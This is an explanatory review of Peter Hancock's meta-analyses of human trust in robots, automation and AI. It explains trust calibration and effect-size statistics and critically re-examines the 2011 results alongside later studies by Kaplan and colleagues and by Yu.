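# Peter A. Hancock's meta-analyses of human trust in robots, automation and AI

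## What is trust calibration, and how can a meta-analysis study trust?

Trust calibration is the match between what a person believes a machine can do and what it can actually do. Trust is miscalibrated when someone sends a robot across rubble it cannot cross, or keeps it in the truck when it could have crossed easily. The idea belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment. Peter A. Hancock and a changing group of colleagues have produced one body of numerical evidence on what makes people trust machines through a series of meta-analyses, which statistically pool the results of many studies.

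Hancock is a psychologist at the University of Central Florida. According to *Peter Hancock, D.Sc., Ph.D* (2024), a profile from FABBS, a federation of behavioral-science societies, he is the second person to be elected president of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society twice, and he has sat on the science advisory boards of the US Air Force and the US Army.

Every analysis in the series has a military connection. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) presented the first analysis as a technical report for the US Army Research Laboratory, under a contract with Hancock as principal investigator. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) is a shorter journal version. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*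 (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) widened the question from robots to automation in general. Schaefer and Chen both worked at the Army laboratory. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2020) returned to robots with newer studies, and *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) pooled 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms. By this time the Air Force had taken over from the Army. Both papers have an author at the Air Force Research Laboratory, and in *Trust in AI* (2021), a set of slides for a National Academies workshop, Hancock credits that laboratory's Human Insight and Trust program with sponsoring the AI analysis.

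### Trust, reliance and calibration

Hancock and colleagues took their definition of trust from a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See. Trust is a person's attitude that an agent, either human or machine, will help achieve that person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Vulnerability matters because nobody needs to trust a machine whose failure would not harm them.

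Reliance is what a person does with the machine, such as following its advice, leaving it to work alone or switching it off. Trust and reliance usually go together, but not always. A soldier may distrust a robot and use it anyway because an officer said to, and a volunteer in a laboratory may rate a robot as highly trustworthy on a questionnaire and still grab the controls when it approaches a wall. Almost all the robot studies in the 2011 analysis measured trust by questionnaire, once, after a single interaction. Hancock and colleagues warn that what people report doesn't always match what they do. The pooled results therefore describe reported trust, and how far they apply to reliance is a separate empirical question.

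Overtrust means trusting a machine more than its abilities warrant. It leads to misuse, such as giving a robot a job it wasn't designed to do. Distrust means trusting a machine less than its abilities warrant. It leads to disuse, where the operator turns off or ignores a machine that would have helped.

Hancock and colleagues use two military robots to show how widely trust varies. A bomb-disposal unit named its robot "Sgt. Talon", promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts, the American medal for troops wounded in action. Some of this affection was well founded. Sergeant Michael Maxson, whose account appears in Reason's *Do Androids Dream They Hear Electric Men and Monkeys in the Jungle*, said that the robot had kept working through explosions in front of it and "always got the job done". But Maxson also recalled a mission on which the robot broke down and an explosion destroyed its replacement,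 and remarked that it was as if "he shut down because he knew something bad would happen". He may have been joking, but taken literally, the remark credits the robot with foresight, and a unit that planned around that would be overtrusting the robot.

The other robot is SWORD, a remotely operated vehicle with a machine gun, which the Army sent to Iraq in 2007. According to both 2011 papers, SWORD was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because they did not trust it to function properly in dangerous situations. The journal version attributes this distrust to technical malfunctions that had made the robot move unexpectedly.

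Press reports complicate this account. Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, in National Defense magazine, described three of the robots, called SWORDS, stuck behind sandbags. An executive at the manufacturer told Magnuson that senior Army leaders had safety concerns about sending them on combat missions. According to *Gun-toting robots*, a short article on the same deployment, the users had orders to keep them in fixed positions. Kevin Fahey, the Army's program executive for ground combat systems, said that the turret had moved without a command, though the gun had never fired by itself, and that "everybody lost confidence in it".

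So the decision seems to have been the commanders' at least as much as the soldiers'. It also isn't clear that SWORD is a case of poor calibration. Hancock and colleagues offer it as an example of distrust leading to disuse, but low trust seems fairly accurate for a machine gun whose turret moves without a command. Judging whether trust is too low or too high requires measuring both what the machine can do and what people think of it.

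Trust also affects how long an operator leaves a robot alone. The 2011 papers define neglect tolerance as the decline in a semi-autonomous robot's performance as the operator's attention goes to other tasks, or as the task gets harder. A robot that drives well unattended for ten minutes can be neglected for longer than one that gets stuck after thirty seconds. An operator who trusts the second robot too much will look away too long, then have to work out where it is and what has gone wrong. Too little neglect is also harmful, because an operator who watches a competent robot continuously isn't doing their own job. An operator with well-calibrated trust would know when to look. If soldiers know that a robot has trouble with a particular kind of obstacle, they can watch the robot on ground with such obstacles and leave it alone elsewhere.

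### What might raise or lower trust

Before pooling study results, Hancock and colleagues compiled a list of antecedents, meaning factors that might raise or lower trust. They drew these from the existing literature and from experts in the military, industry and universities, and sorted them into three groups, each with two subdivisions.

| Group | Subdivision | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Abilities | prior experience, expertise, workload |
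| Human | Personality | self-confidence, general propensity to trust, comfort with robots |
| Robot | Performance | reliability, predictability, number of false alarms, level of automation |
| Robot | Attributes | humanlike features, "personality", physical closeness to the user |
| Environment | Team | culture, in-group membership, a shared understanding of the work |
| Environment | Task | type of task, complexity, need to multitask |

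The later analyses keep this structure but rename the groups. "Environment" became "context" in 2020, and the AI paper's groups are the human trustor (the one who trusts), the AI trustee (the one trusted) and their shared context.

The split between a robot's performance and its attributes matters most for calibration. Reliability is part of what a machine can do, so if people trust a reliable robot more, their trust is at least moving in the right direction. Politeness isn't part of what a machine can do, yet the Army report cites earlier work in which a robot's good manners could make up for poor reliability in winning people's trust.

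Some of the sorting is debatable. The Army report lists "compliance with the robot" among the human abilities that might influence trust. Compliance is a form of reliance, so treating it as a consequence of trust would be at least as natural. A correlation between the two doesn't show which comes first.

### Putting different studies on one scale

One laboratory might ask people to rate their trust in a robot from 1 to 7 and another from 0 to 100, so averaging the raw ratings would make no sense. Meta-analysts first convert each result into an effect size, a standard measure of how strongly a factor is related to trust.

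For experiments that compare groups, the measure is Cohen's d. Take an invented example. One group works with a robot that rarely fails and gives it an average trust rating of 5.0 out of 7. A second group works with a robot that often fails and gives it 4.3. Within each group the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual ratings typically fall from the group's average, is 1.0. Then

d = (5.0 − 4.3) / 1.0 = 0.7

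The groups differ by seven-tenths of a standard deviation. On the 0-to-100 scale, averages of 62 and 55 with a standard deviation of 10 would also give 0.7, which is the point of the exercise. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.7 means that the average person with the reliable robot reports more trust than about 76 percent of the people with the unreliable one. That's a substantial difference, though the two groups still overlap a great deal. (The 2016 automation analysis reports g, which is d with a small correction for small samples. For most purposes one can read them the same way.)

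In studies without groups to compare, researchers measure two things in the same people, such as how predictable each person finds a robot and how much they trust it, and calculate the correlation, r. It runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so an r of 0.25 corresponds to about 6 percent.

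Hancock and colleagues labelled effect sizes using benchmarks they attribute to the statistician Jacob Cohen. A d of 0.20 or less is small, 0.50 is medium and 0.80 or more is large. The matching values for r are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40. Cohen's usual figures for r are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, so a correlation counts as "large" at a lower value in this work than in much of psychology. The labels are conventions and don't show whether an effect would matter to someone operating a robot.

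An r can be converted into a d and back, and the Army report's appendix lists every correlation in both forms. For instance, an r of 0.48 between predictability and trust also appears as an effect size of 1.08. Correlations and experiments are pooled separately because they can establish different things. If people who call a robot reliable also trust it, they may have come to trust it because it is reliable, or they may have already trusted it and judged its mistakes kindly. An experimenter can rule out the second explanation by making the robot fail more often for some participants, chosen at random. Averaging the two kinds of result would give a number with no clear causal meaning.

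### The average effect and the spread around it

The next step is to combine the effect sizes. A large study estimates its effect more precisely than a small one, so Hancock and colleagues weighted each effect by the reciprocal of its variance, where a larger variance means a less precise estimate. For example, if a study of 200 people finds a d of 0.7 and a study of 50 people finds 0.2, the larger study has about four times the weight. The pooled estimate is then (4 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.6, compared with a simple average of 0.45.

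A 95 percent confidence interval shows the uncertainty in this pooled average. For the two invented studies, it would run from about 0.35 to 0.85. If researchers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. More participants make the interval narrower.

The interval doesn't show the range of effects in different settings. Suppose reliability has a d of 1.2 for bomb-disposal robots and 0 for robot vacuum cleaners. With enough participants, and equal weight on both, one could estimate the average of 0.6 very precisely, but it would describe neither robot. This variation between studies, beyond what chance in sampling people would produce, is called heterogeneity.

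Effects vary a good deal in the 2011 analysis. Across ten correlational studies with 1,228 participants, Hancock and colleagues report an average r of 0.26, with a confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.31. They took the interval's exclusion of zero as confirmation that the relationship is "consistent and substantive", but it doesn't show that the relationship is consistent. The same row of their results gives the variance of the effects as 0.14, of which sampling error accounts for only 0.01. The remaining 0.13 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.36, which is larger than the average effect. At face value, the true correlation would therefore be strongly positive in some settings and negative in others. The individual correlations in the Army report's appendix do range from −0.52 to +0.86, though they cover many different antecedents and include some chance variation.

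The interval is probably too narrow, even for the average. Its width is what one would expect from a single study of 1,228 people, as if all ten studies had estimated the same quantity. A rough calculation that allows for differences between the studies gives an interval from about 0.03 to 0.49.

When the residual variance is large, meta-analysts look for moderators, which are features of the studies that change the size of the effect, such as the kind of robot or task. To decide whether to look for them, Hancock and colleagues used a rule of thumb from the methodologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt, under which studies are treated as agreeing if sampling error accounts for at least 75 percent of the variance. For the overall correlation, it accounted for 5 percent. They add that a small number of studies can also produce a low figure, and ten studies is a small number to divide further.

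## What did the 2011 meta-analysis find about trust in robots?

Hancock and colleagues concluded from their 2011 analysis that a robot's performance affects people's trust more than anything about the person or the setting does. That is plausible, but the analysis covered fewer than twenty papers, and at least one, probably two, had nothing to do with robots.

### Finding and sifting the papers

Hancock and colleagues searched psychology, engineering and computing databases, dissertations and the Army laboratory's own reports for work on robots and trust. They also checked reference lists and asked their experts for anything they had missed. Then they searched again, pairing "robot" and "trust" with terms from their list of antecedents, such as "false alarm", "workload" and "culture", until they found no new papers.

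To be included, a paper had to meet four criteria. It had to measure trust as an outcome, which ruled out experiments that varied trust to see its effect on something else. The trust had to be in a robot. Software that only recommends decisions didn't count because, unlike a robot, it doesn't move around or act on its surroundings. Participants had to watch or interact with the robot, which could be virtual. The paper also had to contain enough statistics to calculate an effect size.

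The two versions of the analysis describe the sifting differently. In the Army report, Hancock and colleagues start with 168 articles. They discard 78 on trust in something other than a robot and 42 that contain no data. They then drop 29 empirical papers, of which 23 didn't measure trust as an outcome and 6 lacked the necessary statistics. That leaves 19. In the journal version, 29 is the number of empirical papers they collected, before applying the criteria. The difference matters for judging how selective the analysis was. On the Army report's figures about 40 percent of the empirical robot papers survived, and on the journal's about 65 percent. (The report's appendices list only 18 different papers, so the 19 may be a miscount as well.)

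Ten papers supplied 69 correlations, and a second set of papers supplied 47 experimental effects. Four papers were in both sets. The second set has eleven papers in the journal version and twelve in the Army report, because two of the papers describe the same data.

### The pooled results

The number of papers behind each average, which meta-analysts call k, is small. A paper that covers several kinds of antecedent is counted in several rows.

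| Antecedents | k, correlations | Average r | k, experiments | Average d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10 | +0.26 | 11 | +0.71 |
| Robot | 8 | +0.24 | 8 | +0.67 |
| Robot performance | 5 | +0.34 | 2 | +0.71 |
| Robot attributes | 5 | +0.03 | 8 | +0.47 |
| Human | 7 | +0.09 | 2 | −0.02 |
| Environment | 4 | +0.11 | 5 | +0.47 |

The top row is hard to interpret because it averages the effects of things as different as a robot's reliability and a participant's gender. The other rows are more useful. Robot factors have the largest average effect in both kinds of study, and among them performance has a larger effect than attributes. Hancock and colleagues call performance and attributes "the primary drivers of trust" and stress performance in particular. They acknowledge that the experimental figure for performance is based on only two studies, but point out that both found a sizeable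 effect.

### Where the performance result comes from

The Army report's appendices list every effect, so it's possible to see which papers produced the averages. One can average the correlations within each of the five papers on performance. (This seems to be how Hancock and colleagues treated papers with several effects: where their tables give an experimental figure for a single paper, it matches the simple average of the effects in the appendix.) The results are:

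| Paper | Number of correlations | Average r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenney, Rogers and Pew (1998) | 1 | +0.86 |
| Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) | 5 | +0.62 |
| Looije and colleagues (2010) | 1 | +0.20 |
| Ross (2008) | 11 | +0.03 |
| Kidd and Breazeal (2004) | 1 | −0.44 |

The two highest figures don't seem to come from research on robots. The 1998 article is called "Pilot Opinions of Cockpit Automation Issues", and Tenney, Rogers and Pew (1995) had written on the same subject for NASA in *Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues*. Most people wouldn't call an airliner's automated cockpit a robot, and it's hard to see how a study of it could meet the second criterion.

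The evidence is better for Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004), because their data appear to come from Daly's master's thesis. *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002) reports five correlations that match the five in the appendix to two decimal places, and Biros and Gunsch sat on the thesis committee. Daly's 40 participants were Air Force graduate students and officer cadets. They acted as weapons directors on a radar plane, sending simulated aircraft against an enemy, and could either direct the aircraft by hand or accept the software's recommendations. The criteria exclude this kind of decision aid, and the Army report lists the 2004 paper among the articles it rejected, under "Automation Trust".

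Four of the five correlations, ranging from 0.48 to 0.69, relate trust to how predictable or dependable participants found the software. The fifth, 0.68, relates trust to the share of the software's recommendations that participants accepted. This share measures reliance, but the appendix lists it under "level of automation", as if it were a cause of trust.

Daly's experiment shows why the distinction matters, because being busy made people rely more on software they doubted. Daly told half the participants that an enemy attack on the system had put its recommendations in doubt. After the session, their trust averaged about 3.5 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.8 for the others. Among those given this warning, participants with few aircraft to manage accepted 42 percent of the recommendations and those with many accepted 62 percent, though the busier group reported slightly less trust.

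The published correlation of 0.34 between robot performance and trust depends on these two papers' evidence about cockpits and decision software. The other three papers average −0.07, and no weighting could raise that average above 0.20, the highest of the three results. Three papers with such different results can't show much, so they don't establish that performance is unimportant.

Even with all the papers included, the ranking of performance above attributes depends on the weight each paper gets. If every paper counts equally, attributes correlate with trust slightly more strongly (0.28) than performance does (0.25). The appendices don't list the sample sizes needed to check the weights.

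### The two experiments on performance

Experiments are better evidence of what causes trust, but only one of the two on performance varied reliability. That experiment, in Ross's (2008) dissertation *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, simulated a search of an office building by unmanned ground vehicles. Participants looked for people or objects such as a terrorist, an unconscious civilian or a homemade bomb, with recommendations from two aids. Ross led them to believe that the aids were two people, two similar robots or two different robots, and varied how often each aid was right.

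The appendix lists nine comparisons of reliability from this dissertation. Their effect sizes range from −0.08 to +1.12 and average 0.71, so people generally reported more trust in the more reliable aid. Ross also found that people adjusted their reliance, though imperfectly, to the aids' actual reliability. When one aid was better than the other, people's opinion of each depended partly on the quality of the other.

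This is good evidence that people notice reliability and respond to it. But every experimental effect of reliability in the meta-analysis comes from this one dissertation, which Hancock co-supervised, so the analysis contains no independent replication of its main finding. Including the dissertation was not improper.

The same dissertation also contributed nine correlations between reliability and trust, which average −0.02. It's unclear from the appendix what was correlated with what, and therefore why the experimental comparisons show a substantial effect and the correlations show none. One possibility is that some of the correlations come from groups in which reliability hardly varied. Altogether the dissertation supplied 26 of the 69 correlations and 12 of the 47 experimental effects.

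In the other experiment, Tsui, Desai and Yanco (2010) asked people about robots from a bystander's point of view. According to the appendix, people trusted slower robot behaviors more than faster ones. The six effects average 0.74, close to the figure for reliability. But a slow robot may be safer to stand next to without being any better at its job, so the two experiments don't confirm each other despite their similar averages.

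### How wide should the intervals be?

The earlier calculation for the overall correlation suggested that the published confidence intervals are too narrow. The same problem affects the rest of the results. Appendix B of the Army report mentions that Hancock and colleagues calculated 95 percent intervals but gives no formula. The following one reproduces all ten published intervals to within rounding error:

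r ± 1.96 √(s²e / k)

Here s²e is the variance from sampling error alone. For the experiments, d replaces r. For robot performance, s²e is 0.01 and k is 5, which gives 0.34 ± 0.09, or 0.25 to 0.43, the same as the published interval.

But the observed variance of the five studies' results, s²r, is 0.43, more than forty times the sampling error. If one wants to know what studies of robot performance would find on average, and not just what these five would find with more participants, the observed variance is the one to use:

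0.34 ± 1.96 √(0.43 / 5) = 0.34 ± 0.57

The interval now runs from −0.23 to +0.91. The table below applies the same arithmetic to the other published results.

| Average | Published interval | Interval from observed variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Correlations** | | |
| All antecedents | +0.21 to +0.31 | +0.03 to +0.49 |
| Robot | +0.16 to +0.31 | −0.08 to +0.56 |
| Robot performance | +0.25 to +0.43 | −0.23 to +0.91 |
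| Robot attributes | −0.09 to +0.15 | −0.22 to +0.28 |
| Human | 0.00 to +0.19 | −0.19 to +0.37 |
| Environment | +0.02 to +0.20 | −0.22 to +0.44 |
| **Experiments** | | |
| All antecedents | +0.53 to +0.89 | +0.41 to +1.01 |
| Robot | +0.48 to +0.85 | +0.40 to +0.94 |
| Robot attributes | +0.28 to +0.65 | +0.12 to +0.82 |
| Environment | +0.23 to +0.71 | +0.07 to +0.87 |

Among the correlations, only the overall average still excludes zero. The experimental results hold up much better, and the effect of robot factors stays clearly positive. (The published tables give no intervals for the experimental effects of human factors and robot performance, which have two studies each.)

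These figures are rough. The multiplier of 1.96 suits large numbers of studies. For five studies, a stricter calculation would use about 2.78, and the interval for the environment's experimental effect would then no longer exclude zero. However, the variance of 0.43 may be too high. The five paper averages for robot performance have a variance of about 0.26, which would give an interval from −0.11 to +0.79, still including zero.

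The experiments give good reason to think that changing a robot changes how much people trust it, but they don't establish whether its performance matters more than its attributes. The experimental average for performance, 0.71, lies within the wider, recalculated interval for attributes.

Some attributes do affect trust consistently. Three of the experiments compared a robot in the same room with one that participants saw remotely. Participants trusted the nearby robot more in all three, with effect sizes from 0.37 to 1.45. This is among the more replicated findings in the analysis, and it is unrelated to how well the robot works.

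### Human and environmental factors

Hancock and colleagues write that the intervals for the human and environmental correlations both include zero, and infer that neither human nor environmental factors are strongly associated with trust. But their table gives the environmental interval as +0.02 to +0.20, which excludes zero. The recalculated interval does include zero, so their cautious wording is reasonable even though the published numbers don't support it.

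A more serious problem affects the human average in the experiments, which combines two papers. Kidd (2003) found practically no difference between men and women, with an effect of +0.01. Scopelliti, Giuliani and Fornara (2005) found that young adults trusted robots more than older adults did, with effects of −0.93, −1.33 and −0.39. Those three effects average −0.88, but the published average of the two papers is −0.02.

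A simple average of +0.01 and −0.88 would be about −0.44. To get −0.02, the paper that found +0.01 would need about 97 percent of the weight. The two papers had 202 participants between them, so if they were weighted by sample size, the study of age would have had about seven. It's unlikely that anyone compared age groups with so few people, so a calculation or typing error seems more probable. Either way, "very small effects for human factors" poorly describes two papers when one found a large effect of age.

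The minus sign is also arbitrary. Hancock and colleagues explain that a more positive effect means more trust. This makes sense for reliability, which can be higher or lower, but age groups and nationalities have no such order, so the sign depends on which group the researchers subtract from the other. In the appendix, Chinese participants trust a robot more than Germans do in one study, and Americans trust one more than Chinese participants do in two others. All three differences count as positive, while the age differences count as negative. If the researchers had treated age like culture, a simple average of the two human papers would have been about +0.45, almost the same as the +0.47 for the environment.

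Much of the environmental average comes from the comparison of Chinese and German participants, which had an effect of 1.70. The other four papers average about 0.25.

The average correlation for human factors was 0.09, but some individual correlations were much larger. Four that the appendix lists under personality traits, from two papers, range from 0.35 to 0.77. Those for attitudes towards robots range from −0.52 to +0.70. The average seems to be near zero because different human factors matter in different directions, rather than because none of them matter.

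Hancock and colleagues warn against concluding that people's characteristics are unimportant. They attribute the weak result to a shortage of research on factors such as operators' experience, training, self-confidence, workload and general propensity to trust. The warning was justified, as the 2016 analysis of automation found a larger effect of people's characteristics.

### What the analysis offers for calibration

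In the abstract of the journal version, Hancock and colleagues suggest that changing a robot's design might reduce poor calibration of trust. They reason that robot factors have the largest effects, and that designers can alter a robot far more easily than they can alter its users. This is a fair argument about raising or lowering trust, but raising trust improves calibration only if trust was too low to begin with. Making a robot more reliable will probably raise trust, but it also raises the level of trust the robot deserves.

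Their advice on training is similar. They report that soldiers have left some robots in the box because the robots had a bad reputation or seemed complex, and they recommend training that "encourages trust in specific robots". That would help if people were wrongly avoiding a good robot, but it would produce overtrust in a robot that deserved its bad reputation. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest a better aim of preparing people to work with a robot so that their beliefs about it come closer to what it can do.

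None of the 116 effects in the analysis compares people's beliefs about a robot with what it could do, so they can't show whether either remedy works. Hancock and colleagues leave that comparison to future research.

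## How did the picture change with automation, newer robot studies and AI?

In the 2011 robot analysis, people's own characteristics seemed to have almost no effect on their trust. In the 2016 analysis by Hancock's group, which covered automation in general, these characteristics seemed to matter about as much as the machine did.

### Automation, 2016

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, Schaefer, Hancock and colleagues asked what affects trust in all kinds of automation, including autopilots, alarms, software that recommends decisions, and robots. They had already written an Army report with the same main title to compare automation with their findings on robots. They reasoned that automation is a key part of a robot, so whatever affects trust in one may affect trust in the other.

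Thirty studies supplied 164 comparisons between groups, and sixteen supplied 63 correlations. The robot analysis had only eleven papers with group comparisons and ten with correlations. The last column of the table converts each correlation to the same scale as the group comparisons, using the standard formula d = 2r / √(1 − r²).

| Antecedents | Average g | Average r | r converted to d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
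| All | +0.48 | +0.34 | 0.72 |
| Human | +0.49 | +0.16 | 0.32 |
| Automation | +0.53 | +0.41 | 0.90 |

In the group comparisons, human and automation factors have nearly the same average effect. In the correlations, automation factors are well ahead.

One likely reason is that people who already trust a machine rate it more favorably, which raises the correlation. Experiments avoid this problem, so 0.53 is probably a better guide than 0.90 to the effect of changing a machine's design.

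Human factors show the opposite pattern, with 0.49 in the group comparisons and 0.32 in the correlations. Researchers who compare groups often choose contrasting ones, such as people in their twenties and seventies. Leaving out everyone in between makes age look more important than it would in a correlation across all ages. The two sets of studies may also have covered different antecedents. Because researchers can't randomly assign age or personality, the 0.49 figure doesn't necessarily describe a causal effect.

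The corresponding human average in 2011 was −0.02. The two analyses covered different kinds of machines, so the large increase to +0.49 isn't evidence that people's characteristics had started to matter more. The 2011 rules excluded software that only recommends decisions (although Daly's data on such software were included anyway), whereas the 2016 analysis covered automation of all kinds. A user's expertise and confidence could easily matter more with a decision aid, where they have to judge each recommendation, than with a robot they watch for ten minutes.

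The 2011 figure was also a poor baseline for comparison. Correcting its probable calculation error and subtracting the age groups in the opposite order would have made it about +0.45, so the human effect may barely have changed.

Schaefer and colleagues found too few environmental effects to pool. In 2011 the group had averaged environmental effects from as few as four papers, so either automation research had largely ignored the setting or the group had become stricter about what it would pool. Schaefer and colleagues intended their results to improve work with automation, especially in high-risk or extreme conditions, where the setting could matter a great deal.

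### Robots again, 2020

A sequential meta-analysis updates an earlier one by pooling the results again as new studies appear. In *Evolving Trust in Robots*, Hancock and colleagues built on the 2011 analysis and reported where the old and new results agreed and differed.

The main reason to repeat the meta-analysis is to get a more precise estimate. The five correlational studies of robot performance in the 2011 meta-analysis varied so much that a realistic confidence interval was 0.34 ± 0.57. With fifteen studies that varied just as much, the margin would be about 0.33. Halving it to about 0.28 would take twenty studies, four times as many as in 2011, and the field had produced only about 19 usable papers of any kind by then.

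With more studies, a meta-analysis can also examine narrower factors. A single paper on a robot's gaze leaves nothing to pool, but once there are four or five, gaze can be analyzed separately instead of being averaged into "robot attributes". The research had broadened by 2020. The works that Hancock and colleagues cite include studies of a humanoid robot's gaze, faulty robots, the effects of blame, and whether people respond better to healthcare instructions from a robot or a tablet.

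Repeating a meta-analysis with newer studies doesn't remove mistakes from the original set unless someone rechecks that set. If the papers on cockpits and decision software stayed in the robot sample, adding newer studies would reduce their influence but not eliminate it.

Hancock and colleagues reported that the new evidence supported all three categories of antecedent (human, robot and context), and that several more individual antecedents now had a significant effect on trust. They hoped people would use these to promote appropriate levels of trust in robots.

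The support for the three categories shows only that each has some effect on trust, since almost anything that could affect trust belongs to the person, the robot or the context. That was still worth establishing for human-related factors, given their weak result in 2011.

The individual antecedents are more useful to a designer but carry more risk of false positives. An antecedent counts as significant if its 95 percent interval excludes zero. If researchers tested twenty antecedents that had no effect, about one would appear significant by chance, and more would if the intervals were too narrow, as they were in 2011.

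### AI, 2021

When Kaplan, Kessler, Brill and Hancock wrote *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, several meta-analyses had covered trust in robots and automation, but none was devoted to AI. They wanted to know which factors predict trust in AI and whether those factors differ by the kind of AI. The 65 articles they analyzed covered four kinds: chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and "plain algorithms", which have no body or character for the user to interact with.

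In his 2021 slides, Hancock listed six rules for including an article. It had to come from a peer-reviewed journal or conference proceedings, treat trust in AI as an outcome in at least one analysis, and contain enough statistics to calculate an effect size. The participants had to be adults and could not come from a vulnerable group, such as medical patients. The article had to be available in English, and no data could count twice.

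These rules differ from those of 2011 in ways that affect what the results mean. They don't require participants to use an AI system or even watch one, so a survey about driverless cars could qualify even if no respondent had ever been in one. They also exclude patients, who are among the people with the most to lose from a bad medical algorithm.

Read strictly, the first rule would also exclude dissertations such as Ross's, which supplied all the experimental evidence on reliability in 2011. Kaplan and colleagues may have been less strict in practice, since their rule against counting data twice uses a dissertation as its example. Peer review provides some check on quality, but studies that find no effect are harder to publish, so leaving out unpublished work tends to inflate the averages.

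Kaplan and colleagues found that every category they examined predicted trust. So did many individual antecedents, including the AI's reliability and its anthropomorphism (how humanlike it seems). They pointed out that some influences on trust don't affect how well the AI performs. For example, a friendly voice can make a navigation system seem more human without improving its directions. They expected designers to use the findings to raise or lower people's trust in a system as needed.

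According to *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), the human-related effects in this analysis were small overall, and the known influences on trust had the least predictive power for chatbots. That makes the analysis harder to apply now, since chatbots are the closest of the four kinds to today's AI assistants. Kaplan and colleagues published their paper in May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbots in the articles they analyzed probably handled mostly narrow jobs such as customer service, often with prepared answers. Today's assistants can write programs, discuss diagnoses and give advice on divorce, so people have much more to judge, and the influences on their trust may be different.

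In his slides, Hancock called rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare" and pointed out that a meta-analysis is only as useful as the studies in it. Every category can be significant even when the evidence is this thin, because a significant average only has to differ from zero. Hancock wanted more studies to stabilize the results. His group was still adding new ones as they appeared and had opened its data to public inspection, but he noted that this work needed funding.

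The slides also describe teamwork between people and AI, and contextual effects in general, as perhaps the most neglected areas. The group's 2023 meta-analysis of trust between people suggests that this gap may be large. It covered 338 works, and about 800 of its 2,125 correlations concerned context. How trustworthy people found someone had an average correlation of 0.27 with their own characteristics, 0.34 with the other person's characteristics, and 0.28 with context.

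Between people, then, context matters about as much as who is doing the trusting. Belonging to the same group had an average correlation of 0.57 with perceived trustworthiness, compared with 0.32 for the other person's reliability. Whether people extend the same favor to a machine on their own team is an empirical question, and in 2021 there was little research to answer it with. (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2025) later corrected the 2023 paper, which had appeared without its list of included studies.)

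### What other researchers have found

Other groups have since pooled much of the same literature. In *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, Yu (2025) combined 592 effect sizes from 104 articles, some published as late as 2023. Yu excluded another 67 articles because they lacked a sample size or a usable effect size, so poor reporting remains as much of an obstacle as it was in 2011.

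Yu's results are correlations (ρ) corrected for the imprecision of questionnaires, and the correction makes them somewhat larger. For example, if two questionnaires each have a reliability of 0.88, a raw correlation of 0.28 becomes 0.28 / 0.88 = 0.32. The table gives both 95 percent confidence intervals and 80 percent credibility intervals. An 80 percent credibility interval is the range that would contain 80 percent of the true correlations across different settings.

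| Antecedent | Average ρ | Confidence interval | Credibility interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived ability of the AI | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 0.56 to 0.85 |
| Attitude towards technology | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 | 0.18 to 1.11 |
| Social influence | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.71 |
| Quality of the AI's information | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.48 | 0.04 to 0.70 |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
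| Transparency | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.51 |
| AI performance | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 | −0.09 to 0.56 |
| Experience with AI | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 | −0.14 to 0.54 |

(Social influence is the belief that people who matter to you think you should use AI. The upper limit of 1.11 for attitude towards technology is impossible for a correlation, and shows how unsettled that estimate is.)

Yu's results agree with those of Kaplan and colleagues on the main points. Performance, anthropomorphism and several user characteristics are all associated with trust. Yu's results do not support the 2011 idea that performance matters most. Anthropomorphism has a higher average than performance, but the confidence intervals overlap, and removing one extreme study reduces the anthropomorphism average to 0.28, compared with 0.24 for performance. Ranking the two factors from these figures would be as unwise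 as ranking them from the 2011 figures.

The correlation between AI performance and trust varies widely between settings. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about one setting in six would have a negative correlation, meaning that people would trust better-performing AI less.

The highest figure, 0.70 for perceived ability, needs some caution, because a participant who agrees that an AI is competent and then agrees that they trust it is answering nearly the same question twice. Yu's performance category, at 0.24, also includes perceptions, such as whether users find the AI easy to use and expect it to help them. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show whether people respond to how capable an AI seems rather than how capable it is.

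Yu also compared different ways of measuring trust, which matters because Hancock's 2011 results came almost entirely from questionnaires. AI performance had an average correlation of 0.28 with trust as an attitude, but only 0.14 with trusting behavior. Older people reported slightly less trust than younger people (−0.06) but behaved more trustingly (+0.13). Yu's test of whether the type of measure changes the results was not significant, so these differences are suggestive at best, though they fit Hancock's earlier warning about self-reported trust.

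Yu found that people who trusted AI more tended to perform worse, with a correlation of −0.38. They may have followed bad advice, or people who were struggling with a task may have been more inclined to trust the AI. It isn't possible to tell which from a correlation, and few studies have looked at what happens after people decide to trust.

Researchers have also studied whether people accept AI in place of a human, which is connected to trust but distinct from it. In *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) pooled 40 studies and found that the perceived usefulness of AI influenced acceptance indirectly, through trust and attitudes.

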